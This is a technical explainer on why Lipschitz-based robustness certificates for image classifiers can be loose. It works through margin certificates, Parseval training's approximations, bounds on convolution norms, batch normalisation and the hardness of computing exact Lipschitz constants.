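# Why approximate robustness bounds for classifiers can be loose, and what that means under strong attack

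## What a robustness bound is, and what training puts in its place

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep its prediction when someone slightly changes the input to mislead it. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way mostly lack it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by altering their inputs at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a chain of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a change in its input, and found the bounds very large.

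Researchers have since used calculations of this kind to train networks. Checking the exact condition for robustness takes too much computation on a network of useful size, and training on it would take even more, so they use bounds instead. A bound may be valid but far from the quantity it bounds, or a number used as a bound may not be a valid bound at all.

### Scores, distances and the robust radius

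For an input x, a classifier with C classes computes C scores, F₁(x) to F_C(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin M(x) is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If a digit recogniser gives "7" a score of 4.1 and the next-highest class, "1", a score of 3.0, the margin is 1.1. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input, chosen to make the classifier make a mistake.

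Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates the difference with a two-value input, for which the perturbations within a fixed ℓ2 distance fill a disc and those within a fixed ℓ∞ distance fill a square. The two distances differ much more on real images. A change of ε to each of d pixel values has ℓ∞ size ε but ℓ2 size ε√d, so a radius means very little unless the distance is also given.

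Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines the robust radius at x as

r(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the prediction at x + δ differs from the prediction at x },

which is the distance from x to the nearest point where the prediction changes. This is a definition of stability, and correctness does not enter into it. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at x can remain confidently wrong throughout a neighbourhood. Robust accuracy at a radius ε therefore counts only the inputs that the classifier both gets right and holds steady out to ε.

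Computing r(x) is hard. Li and colleagues write the task as a minimisation problem, which is to find, for each rival class, the point within ε of x where the true class's lead over that rival is smallest. If the lead stays positive against every rival, the classifier is robust at x. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, the exact problem is NP-complete, and the exact methods they survey can take time exponential in the size of the network. Approximation is also hard in general, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the true radius. Training would also require solving the problem again for each image after each update of the weights.

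### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A certificate is a proven lower bound on the robust radius at an input. The cheapest ones need only the margin and one number describing the whole network, its Lipschitz constant. This is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

L = sup ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂.

The constant is global if the pairs x, x′ range over all inputs and local if they range over a neighbourhood of one input. For a single linear layer, x ↦ Wx + b, it equals the spectral norm of W, which is W's largest singular value and the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU has constant 1. The constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole ReLU network, called the product bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz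 Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe it as easy to compute but typically loose.

The step from L to a certificate takes a few lines. Suppose a perturbation δ moves the prediction from class c to class j. At x, the score of c led the score of j by at least M(x). At x + δ, j has drawn level or gone ahead. Write v = F(x + δ) − F(x) for the change in the vector of scores. The shortest v that closes the gap leaves every other score alone and lets the two meet halfway, with c losing M(x)/2 and j gaining M(x)/2. By Pythagoras that v has length M(x)/√2, so any v that changes the prediction is at least that long. But the Lipschitz constant limits the length of v to L·‖δ‖₂. Putting the two together,

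‖δ‖₂ ≥ M(x) / (√2 · L),

and no perturbation smaller than the right-hand side can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, built a training method on this inequality. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove the version for every ℓp distance. With ℓ∞ on both inputs and scores the divisor becomes 2L, because one score can then fall and the other rise by the full permitted amount at once.

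Zhang and colleagues also show that no one can improve the inequality using L alone, since some function with constant L attains it exactly. Any slack in practice must therefore have another source, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two. A tight bound on the Lipschitz constant may be hard to obtain, and even the correct constant describes the worst case, while the network may change much more slowly near x.

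Using more information about the function gives a better certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bound the slope of each score difference F_c − F_j directly, which for a linear classifier gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. They also use local constants, because an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions and change steeply only where one class gives way to another. A global constant must cover those steep borders, while a local constant around a typical input reflects the flat region around it. A constant that holds only within distance R of x covers no perturbation longer than R, so the certificate is the smaller of R and the margin divided by the local constant. The local constant must itself be bounded, which Hein and Andriushchenko did for kernel methods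 and for networks with one hidden layer.

The formula also shows why a large margin is not evidence of robustness. Doubling every score doubles both the margin and L, so the certificate doesn't change. Brau and colleagues give an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. A standard ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network (one designed to keep L at or below 1) certifies a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. The second network therefore has more than three times the radius with about a thirtieth of the margin.

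A margin can fall by at most √2·L per unit of distance, and the ResNet's falls by about 146 on average, so its Lipschitz constant L must be at least about 100. The ResNet's prediction flips at a distance of 0.07, so its true radius is at most 0.07, whereas 0.24 is a proven minimum. The comparison is therefore safe for this image, but a single image is only an illustration. A radius of 0.24 is also not large in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each by about one step in 255.

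Certificates can also come from methods other than Lipschitz constants. Interval bounds and convex relaxations enclose everything the network can output on a region of inputs, and certify the input if the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the enclosure. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the input and certifies the majority vote, with a guarantee that holds only at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

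### Three optimisation problems

Any ordinary feed-forward network has some Lipschitz constant, but training for accuracy alone does nothing to keep it small. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, set out the task of controlling it as three optimisation problems, each standing in for the one before:

- Over functions: minimise the loss over all functions f whose Lipschitz constant is at most a chosen limit L*.
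- Over networks: minimise the loss over all weights θ for which the network f_θ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L*.
- Over networks, by surrogate: minimise the loss over all weights θ for which L̂(θ) is at most L*, where L̂ is a number that a computer can readily work out from the weights.

The goal is to solve the problem over functions, but its search space is infinite-dimensional. Restricting the search to networks makes it finite-dimensional, but the problem is still intractable because no efficient algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary network. Only the surrogate problem is practical for training, and the most obvious choice for L̂ is the product bound.

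Replacing functions with networks introduces little error if the networks are rich enough to imitate any function within the limit, and Kuang and colleagues rely on universal approximation theory for this. Replacing the true constant with L̂ depends on two separate conditions.

The surrogate must be valid, meaning that L̂(θ) is never below the true constant. Then any weights that satisfy L̂(θ) ≤ L* also have a true constant of at most L*, so the solution is feasible under the original constraint, though not necessarily good.

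The surrogate must also be tight for the solution to be close to optimal. The weights that pass the surrogate test are a subset of those that satisfy the true limit, and the lowest loss on a subset can't be lower than the lowest loss on the whole set. If L̂ stays close to the true constant, the test rejects few weights that satisfy the true limit, and the solution is close to optimal. If L̂ is far too high, the test may exclude the best network that satisfies the true limit.

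A two-neuron example from Kuang and colleagues shows how far apart the two sets can be. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is 1000 × 1000, or a million. Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. Under a limit of L* = 1, the surrogate test still rejects this function. A useful network may contain such a pair alongside its working parts, and the pair can raise the product bound by a factor of a million without affecting any prediction.

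The cost of a loose surrogate also shows in the margins. Take two inputs at ℓ2 distance D to which the network assigns different classes. Between them, the lead of the first class over the second has to fall from at least M(x) to at most −M(x′), and it can fall by no more than √2·L per unit of distance. Hence

M(x) + M(x′) ≤ √2 · L · D.

The Lipschitz constant thus limits how large margins can be. Suppose L̂ overstates the true constant tenfold and training holds L̂ at 1. The true constant is then 0.1, so the network can achieve only a tenth of the margin that the limit was meant to allow. A loss function that rewards wide gaps between scores will stay high, and training can't lower it in the obvious way, by making the slopes steeper.

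Some evidence suggests that early methods ran into this kind of restriction. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) argues that the methods of its day suffered much more from underfitting than from overfitting. Certificates on training data were about as poor as those on fresh data, and neither larger networks nor longer training seemed to help much. An overly strict constraint would produce this pattern, but so would an optimiser that fails to find good weights within a reasonable constraint.

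### Loose bounds and unsound estimates

Tsuzuku and colleagues arrange the quantities at a single input in a chain of inequalities. With the factor √2 written in, and with the perturbation that an attack finds added at the end, it reads:

M/(√2·L̂) ≤ M/(√2·L_global) ≤ M/(√2·L_local) ≤ r(x) ≤ ‖δ_attack‖.

Here L_local must hold over a neighbourhood at least as large as the radius it certifies. The leftmost term is the certificate that a practitioner can compute. Each step to the right removes one approximation, first replacing the surrogate with the true global constant, then the global constant with the local one, and finally the local worst case with the actual boundary. An attack gives an upper bound on r(x), because the robust radius can be no larger than the length of any perturbation that changes the prediction. A better search may find a shorter perturbation.

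A certificate is at most the robust radius, which is at most the size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds. The same order holds across a test set. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly and certified at a stated radius, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack, the share still classified correctly after a given attack, is an upper bound. Li and colleagues point out that when an inexact method cannot certify an input, the input may be fragile or the method too loose. Similarly, Zhao points out that an attack's failure to find an adversarial example is not evidence of robustness. This limit also applies to adversarial training, which fits the network to the perturbations its own search finds.

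The ordering depends on L̂ being at least as large as the true constant. A loose bound is well above the true constant, so every radius it certifies is valid. However, it understates the robustness of a trained network and, if training enforces it, constrains the network more than the stated limit requires.

An unsound estimate L̂ can fall below the true constant, so the proof fails at its first step. Because L̂ is in the denominator, an L̂ that is too small gives a radius that is too large. For example, with a margin of 1 and a true constant of 2, the formula certifies a radius of 0.35. A program that estimates the constant as 1 reports a radius of 0.71, and an adversarial perturbation of length 0.5 may well exist inside the supposedly safe region. Such an estimate can be more accurate on average than a valid bound and still guarantee nothing at any particular input.

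The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), is a well-known example. The method samples gradients at random points near an input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. It then uses that value to estimate a lower bound on the robust radius. The score can be computed for networks far too large for exact verification, and Weng and colleagues found that it agreed well with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed. But an estimate of a lower bound may exceed the true radius, so Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as tighter but not a formal certificate.

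A penalty, or regulariser, raises a similar problem during training. It adds a term to the loss that grows as the weights depart from some desired property, as Parseval training does to keep weight matrices close to orthogonal. Under a hard constraint, every network reachable in training has the property by construction. Brau and colleagues describe a penalty as competing with the classification loss, so the weights approach the permitted set with no guarantee of reaching it. A layer's Lipschitz constant may therefore exceed the target of 1, and putting L = 1 into the certificate formula would be a mistake. The network can still be certified by computing a valid upper bound on L from the final weights and using the radius that this bound gives.

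## How Parseval training approximates its constraint

Parseval training is a way of keeping a network's Lipschitz constant small while the network learns. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, introduced it and named it after Parseval tight frames, which extend the idea of an orthogonal matrix to matrices that are not square. In code it adds very little. After every ordinary training step, a one-line formula moves each weight matrix slightly closer to having orthonormal rows. The theory begins much further back, with the requirement that no small perturbation changes the prediction, and each step from there to the code replaces something exact with something cheaper:

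| What the theory calls for | What Parseval training uses | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction does not change | The loss rises by a limited amount | Yes, in a weaker form |
| The network's Lipschitz constant | A combination of its layers' constants | Yes, but the bound is loose |
| The norm of a convolution | The norm of its kernel, reshaped into a matrix, times a fixed factor | Yes, but the bound is loose |
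| Singular values of at most 1 | Singular values all equal to 1 | Yes, but fewer networks qualify |
| Projection onto the matrices that qualify | One small descent step towards them | No |
| A step on the whole matrix | In large layers, a step on a random sample of rows | No |

The derivation also leaves out batch normalisation, a common type of layer that can undo the control of the weights.

### From decisions to losses

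A prediction either changes or it doesn't, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Cisse and colleagues therefore work with the loss. The usual log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The adversarial loss at ε is the average, over inputs, of the highest loss that any perturbation of size at most ε can produce. Such a perturbation moves the scores by at most Λε, where Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant (L in the certificate formula), and the loss changes by at most λ for each unit that the scores move. Hence

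adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + λΛε,

where the clean loss is the ordinary average on unperturbed inputs. For the log-loss and ℓ2 distance, λ is at most √2.

A limit on the loss also limits mistakes, but only weakly. When a classifier errs, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the log-loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of inputs that some perturbation can push into error is therefore at most the adversarial loss divided by 0.69. For a network with a clean loss of 0.1 and Λ = 1, the adversarial loss at ε = 0.25 is at most 0.45, so up to 65% of inputs could still be misclassified. At ε = 0.5 the bound exceeds 0.69 and no longer limits the error rate. The margin certificate can give a much tighter limit with the same Λ, because it uses the actual margin at each input.

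Tsuzuku and colleagues have a different objection to the change from decisions to losses. Rescaling the scores changes Λ but no prediction, so neither a small Λ nor a large margin is evidence of robustness by itself. The clean loss in the inequality partly guards against reducing Λ by shrinking the scores, since it rises as the scores move closer together (a ten-class network with equal scores has a log-loss of 2.3). Still, Parseval training adds nothing to the loss that rewards a large margin relative to Λ, which is what Tsuzuku and colleagues designed their own method to do.

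### From the network to its layers

Cisse and colleagues bound Λ layer by layer. The bound for each layer is a sum over the earlier layers it draws on. Each term is the earlier layer's bound multiplied by the most that the new layer can amplify a change in that layer's output. For a plain chain of layers, this reduces to the product bound, which can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer in a chain of 28 has a constant of 2, the bound is about 268 million. Parseval training aims for a constant of 1 in every layer, which would make the bound for a chain 1.

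Residual networks need a further change because each block adds its input to the output of its layers, computing x + h(x). If h has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and twelve such blocks in a row can have a constant of 2¹², or 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. Its constant is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. The network learns the averaging weights, and after every update a projection moves them to the nearest non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so this constraint holds exactly. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4. Cisse and colleagues also trained a variant with plain sums, for which the argument for a constant of 1 fails even if the weight matrices are exactly orthogonal.

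Parseval training does not apply its constraint to the last layer, where only weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, limits the weights. Even if every hidden layer met the constraint exactly, the bound for the whole network would equal the norm of the last weight matrix, which need not be 1.

### From "at most 1" to "equal to 1"

To hold the spectral norm of a fully connected layer's weight matrix W at 1, Cisse and colleagues ask for orthonormal rows, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Controlling the lengths alone is not enough, because a matrix of 2,048 identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of √2048, or about 45.

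Cisse and colleagues chose orthogonality partly to save computation. They considered it impractical to compute a layer's largest singular value at every training step unless its rows were orthogonal. Tsuzuku and colleagues later did this without requiring orthogonal rows. They used power iteration, which applies the layer repeatedly to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction that the layer stretches most. They reused the vector from the previous training step, so each step needed only one iteration, which took about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

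The notation in *Parseval Networks* contains a slip at this point. For a matrix with no more rows than columns, the paper gives the condition as WᵀW ≈ I. But the entries of WᵀW are inner products of columns. If W has 2,048 rows and 3,072 columns, WᵀW is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of rank at most 2,048, so it cannot be the identity. The inner products of the rows are in WWᵀ, and for a wide matrix the correct condition is WWᵀ = I. (For a tall matrix it is the columns that can be orthonormal, and WᵀW = I is right.)

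The slip does not affect training. The squared distance of WWᵀ from the identity is the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)², where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. Using WᵀW instead adds 1 for each surplus column, which is a constant, so both have the same gradient. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use the same fact to treat wide and tall matrices with a single penalty.

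Orthonormality is stricter than the theory requires. A layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whenever its singular values are *at most* 1, but orthonormal rows make them all *equal* to 1. A wide matrix with orthonormal rows can still discard some directions because it has fewer outputs than inputs, but a square one preserves the length of every vector, so it can't shrink any direction. In the fully connected networks of Cisse and colleagues, the hidden layers after the first are square, with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs.

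Tsuzuku and colleagues regard this as a defect, arguing that a network that cannot drop unnecessary features may be easier to attack through them. An argument in favour of orthonormality is that it avoids small singular values, which shrink the gradients that travel back through the network during training. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that if a network with a single output has weight matrices of norm at most 1, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere, then one can set all the singular values to 1 without changing the function it computes. Few classifiers have a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so the theorem doesn't fully answer the objection.

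### From a projection to one small step

One could enforce orthonormality by replacing W, after each training step, with the nearest matrix that has it. Cisse and colleagues judged the standard methods for staying on the set of orthonormal matrices too expensive for neural networks. They start instead from the penalty

R(W) = (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Minimising R completely after every training step would restore orthonormality. It would also be slow, and could carry the weights far from where the classification loss had just put them. So they take a single descent step:

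W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

(The exact gradient of R is twice the one they use, which only amounts to a different choice of β.)

The effect of the step is easiest to see on the singular values. Any matrix factors as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal. Then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so the update leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value σ to

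σ(1 + β(1 − σ²)).

Values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow, as intended, at a rate that depends on β. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.0001 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They chose β by performance on held-out images rather than by how well it enforced the constraint.

At β = 0.0003, one step reduces a singular value of 1.5 to 1.4994. When a singular value is close to 1, each step removes a fraction 2β of its remaining deviation from 1, so the deviation halves in about 1,150 steps. That is about three passes through 50,000 training images in batches of 128. Training lasted 200 passes, so the update would have enough time to remove any deviation if nothing else acted on the weights.

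The classification loss also changes the singular values at every step, and it often increases them because larger weights widen the margins. A singular value settles where this effect balances the Parseval update. At 1.05 the update lowers it by about 0.00003 per step, so a loss gradient that raises it by the same amount can hold it there indefinitely. Over a chain of 28 layers, the depth of the CIFAR networks, a 5% excess in each layer multiplies to 1.05²⁸, or about 3.9. A certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would then give radii almost four times as large as the product bound supports.

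With a larger step size, β = 1/2, the update is one step of Björck–Bowie orthogonalisation, an iterative method from 1971 for finding the orthonormal matrix closest to a given one. A singular value of 1.05 goes to 0.996 in a single step. A value of 1.5 overshoots to 0.56, then rises through 0.75, 0.92 and 0.99, reaching 0.9999 on the fifth step. Values above √5 (about 2.24) would diverge, but Brau and colleagues note that first rescaling the matrix to a norm of at most 1 guarantees convergence in practice. They describe the penalty with this step size as the projection algorithm stopped after a few iterations.

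Anil and colleagues ran two or three iterations of the Björck–Bowie method each time the network processed a batch, and 15 or more at the end of training to make the constraint tight. They also put the iterations inside the network, so that the loss gradient is computed through them. Parseval training instead corrects the weights after the gradient update.

For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues weaken the step further. Computing WWᵀW is slow when W has thousands of rows, so they apply the formula to a random subset of the rows. They found that 30% of the rows worked well. This reduces the computation about elevenfold, since it grows with the square of the number of rows. It also slows the correction, because the update makes a given pair of rows more nearly perpendicular only when both are sampled, which happens about once in eleven steps. Cisse and colleagues argue that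 uniform sampling approximates the full penalty accurately as long as the matrix starts out orthogonal and stays nearly so, but keeping it nearly orthogonal is part of what the procedure is supposed to achieve.

Later work has implemented these details differently. *Laplacian Networks* (2018), which uses Parseval training for comparison, applies the update to all rows because its network is smaller, and gives both inputs of a residual sum a fixed weight of 0.5. Two results labeled "Parseval" may therefore come from constraints of different strength.

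### From a convolution to its kernel

Image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights, the kernel, across the image and apply it to each patch. A convolution is a linear operation, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but the matrix is enormous. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) calculates that the matrix for a typical first layer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would have 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

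Cisse and colleagues avoid it by splitting the operation in two. The layer first copies every patch of the input into a column of a new array, and then multiplies that array by a much smaller matrix W′, which contains the kernel with one row per output channel. The multiplication stretches vectors by at most ‖W′‖. The copying can also increase the length, since overlapping patches repeat the same input values. If each value appears in at most n patches, the copied array is at most √n times as long as the original. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a lower bound, so that the norm of the convolution lies in a known range:

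‖W′‖ ≤ ‖Conv‖ ≤ √n ‖W′‖.

For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time across a reasonably large image, n = 9. If it moves two pixels at a time, no value appears in more than four patches, so n = 4. Tsuzuku and colleagues refined Cisse and colleagues' count of the repetitions by accounting for the stride and the image size.

Parseval training keeps the rows of W′ close to orthonormal, which puts ‖W′‖ near 1, and then divides the layer's output by √n. If the rows are exactly orthonormal, the upper bound guarantees that the result has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But by the lower bound, the convolution's norm could already be 1 before the division, so with n = 9, dividing by 3 would reduce it unnecessarily to 1/3.

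Two 3×3 kernels with one input and one output channel show both extremes. The first has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. Its single row has length 1, and the convolution returns the image unchanged, so its norm is 1. Dividing by 3 reduces the norm to 1/3. The second kernel has 1/3 in all nine positions. Its row also has length 1, but on an image of constant brightness each output is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times the input. Its norm approaches 3 on a large image, so dividing by 3 brings it close to 1, as the constraint requires. The two kernels can't be distinguished by row length alone. If ten consecutive layers resemble the first kernel, the signal comes out 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times weaker than the constraint requires.

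In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) describe the effect as a bias towards convolutions with low Lipschitz constants, which limits what the network can express. They also tested a stricter version that makes W′ orthonormal at every step instead of relying on a penalty. This removes the error in enforcing the condition on W′ but keeps the loose factor of √n. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector with a constrained Lipschitz constant, still uses this approach. It reshapes most of its kernels, orthonormalises them with Björck steps and rescales them, because constraining the full convolution matrix directly is intractable.

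The rescaling factor is easy to get wrong. Cisse and colleagues derive it for one-dimensional signals and a kernel of width 2k + 1, where it is √(2k + 1), or √3 for a kernel three values wide. A two-dimensional 3 × 3 kernel needs √9 = 3. The re-implementation in *Laplacian Networks* also divides by √(2k + 1) but defines k as the kernel size, which gives √7, or about 2.6, for a 3 × 3 kernel. On images, that is too small to guarantee a constant of 1, even when the rows are exactly orthonormal.

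#### An orthonormal kernel is not an orthogonal convolution

A convolution's singular values can also vary widely when the rows of its kernel matrix are orthonormal. The kernel with nine entries of 1/3 has a single row of unit length, so it meets the constraint exactly. Yet the convolution triples a constant image and erases repeating stripes of brightness 1, 0 and −1, so its singular values range from 0 to about 3. After the division by 3 they lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the Lipschitz bound valid but is far from the uniform value that Parseval training aims to maintain.

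Under Wang and colleagues' general condition for an orthogonal convolution, each filter must be perpendicular to every other filter and to every overlapping shifted copy of every filter, including copies of itself. Requiring W′ to be orthonormal covers only the unshifted case. In the example, shifting the kernel by one pixel leaves six overlapping entries, so the inner product is 6 × 1/9 = 2/3 when it should be 0. The two conditions are equivalent only when the patches do not overlap, as when a 3 × 3 kernel moves three pixels at a time.

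To test the difference, Wang and colleagues computed all the singular values of one convolutional layer in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the values fell off rapidly. A penalty on the reshaped kernel, of the kind Parseval training uses, slowed the decline. Their own penalty, which includes the shifted copies, kept almost all of the values at 1, though it does not enforce this as a hard constraint would. Their penalty increased the training time of a larger network on ImageNet by 9%, compared with 3% for the kernel penalty.

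#### Tighter bounds on the norm

Reshaping can also give a more accurate bound on the convolution's norm. Singla and Feizi reshape the same h × w kernel into a matrix in four ways, prove that √(hw) times the norm of each matrix is an upper bound on the convolution's norm, and take the smallest of the four bounds. One of the four is the bound behind Parseval training.

They compared the bounds with exact norms in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on ImageNet. For its sixteen 3 × 3 layers, the reshaping used by Parseval training gave bounds between 1.1 and 1.8 times the true norm, well below the worst case of 3. Multiplied over the sixteen layers, these bounds are about 80 times the product of the true norms. Taking the smallest of the four bounds at each layer reduces that factor to about 33. The worst case is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. These layers were trained without an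 orthogonality penalty, so the ratios in a Parseval network may differ.

Some popular training methods estimate a convolution's norm as ‖W′‖ alone, without the factor √n. In the same sixteen layers, the true norm was 1.6 to 2.7 times that estimate. The factor is therefore needed for a valid upper bound, even though the resulting bound is loose.

Singla and Feizi prove their result for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image, whereas most networks pad the edges with zeros. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, derives bounds of the same form for the zero-padded case. With wrap-around edges, a Fourier transform also gives the exact norm. It splits the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the norm of the convolution is the largest norm among them. But for the widest layers of the ResNet-18, this method took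 almost 16 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the four-way bound.

*On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound that handles zero padding directly and becomes tighter as images grow. For one kernel with six input channels, it exceeded the true norm by 0.012 on images 50 pixels wide. Computing the bound requires the maximum of a function over all spatial frequencies, which the paper approximates by evaluating the function on a grid that can miss the peak. In a comparison on 20 kernels from a trained model, the computed value averaged 0.98 to 0.99 of the true norm, slightly too small to be a valid bound even though the theorem's bound is valid. The bound of Singla and Feizi averaged 1.29 to 1.44. A known correction, which in this setting multiplies the grid value by 1.25, restores validity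 but loses much of the gain in tightness.

These tests also used kernels with one output channel. For a layer with many, the bound is the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared contributions, which can be very loose. If a layer passes 64 channels through unchanged, its true norm is 1, but the formula gives √64 = 8. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, leave the kernel in its four-dimensional form. They prove that its tensor spectral norm, a counterpart of the largest singular value for arrays with more than two dimensions, bounds the convolution's norm up to a constant factor for any image size.

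### Batch normalisation

All these bounds concern the weights, but many image networks also have batch normalisation layers between the convolutions. Batch normalisation takes each channel of a layer's output, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset. After training, the averages and standard deviations are fixed, so the layer multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(sᵢ² + c) and shifts it, where sᵢ is the stored standard deviation and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues work out that the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these multipliers in absolute value.

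Nothing keeps the normalisation multipliers below 1. Suppose a Parseval layer has a norm of 1 and one of its channels has a standard deviation of 0.1. With γ = 1, normalisation multiplies that channel by 10. Dividing the layer's weights by 3, as the rule for convolutions prescribes, also divides the standard deviation by 3. Normalisation then multiplies the channel by 30, so the output is unchanged apart from the effect of c.

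If a fully connected layer has exactly orthonormal rows, the singular values of the layer and its normalisation combined are the absolute values of the normalisation's multipliers. The multipliers alone then determine how far the pair can stretch a vector, and the product of the weight norms is no longer an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Cisse and colleagues list batch normalisation among the default settings of their ordinary convolutional networks, and Tsuzuku and colleagues report that the Parseval experiments used it as well. If so, the constraint on the weights did not limit the Lipschitz constant of those networks, though it may have affected their accuracy under attack. To account for normalisation, Tsuzuku and colleagues treat each convolution and the normalisation after it as a single linear operation and compute its norm. Araujo and colleagues add a bound for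 the normalisation layers to their penalty.

### The measured singular values

Cisse and colleagues checked the effect of their update, in the version that samples 30% of the rows, by plotting histograms of singular values for the first and fourth layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The values cluster tightly around 1 with Parseval training but spread widely with ordinary training, which produces nearly as many small values as large ones. Adding weight decay to ordinary training drives many of the values towards zero, especially in the higher layers. Cisse and colleagues report similar histograms for convolutional networks.

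The histograms are good evidence that a weak correction, applied thousands of times, makes the weight matrices nearly orthonormal. They are weaker evidence about the Lipschitz constant, because a layer's norm is its largest singular value and a histogram shows where most of the values lie. In a layer with 2,048 singular values, a single value of 1.5 would be invisible in the plot but would raise the layer's norm by half. For convolutional layers, the weight matrix is the reshaped kernel, and its singular values can be very different from those of the convolution itself.

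Cisse and colleagues also counted how many dimensions account for 99% of the variation in each layer's activations. In the fourth layer, the Parseval network used 56% of the available dimensions, while a network trained with weight decay used 0.5%. Cisse and colleagues interpret this as the Parseval network using its capacity better. The result also confirms the premise of Tsuzuku and colleagues' objection about unnecessary features, which is that orthonormal layers preserve directions that ordinary training would discard. It does not show that those directions make the network easier to attack.

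## Proofs of how loose a bound can be

A trained network's weights are fixed, so its Lipschitz constant is too. Several theorems show how far the product bound can exceed that constant, and some apply to every fast method of computing a bound.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is one linear map (plus a constant), so the input space divides into regions with one such map each. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these maps. Each norm is easy to compute, but there can be a huge number of them. With two inputs, a single layer of 100 hidden units divides the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With that many inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of on and off can occur in the same layer.

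Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that exact computation is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and no biases. Their proof needs only functions of the form

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

The gradient of f at x is the sum of the vectors aₖ whose units are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the aₖ. Finding that subset means maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is an NP-hard problem.

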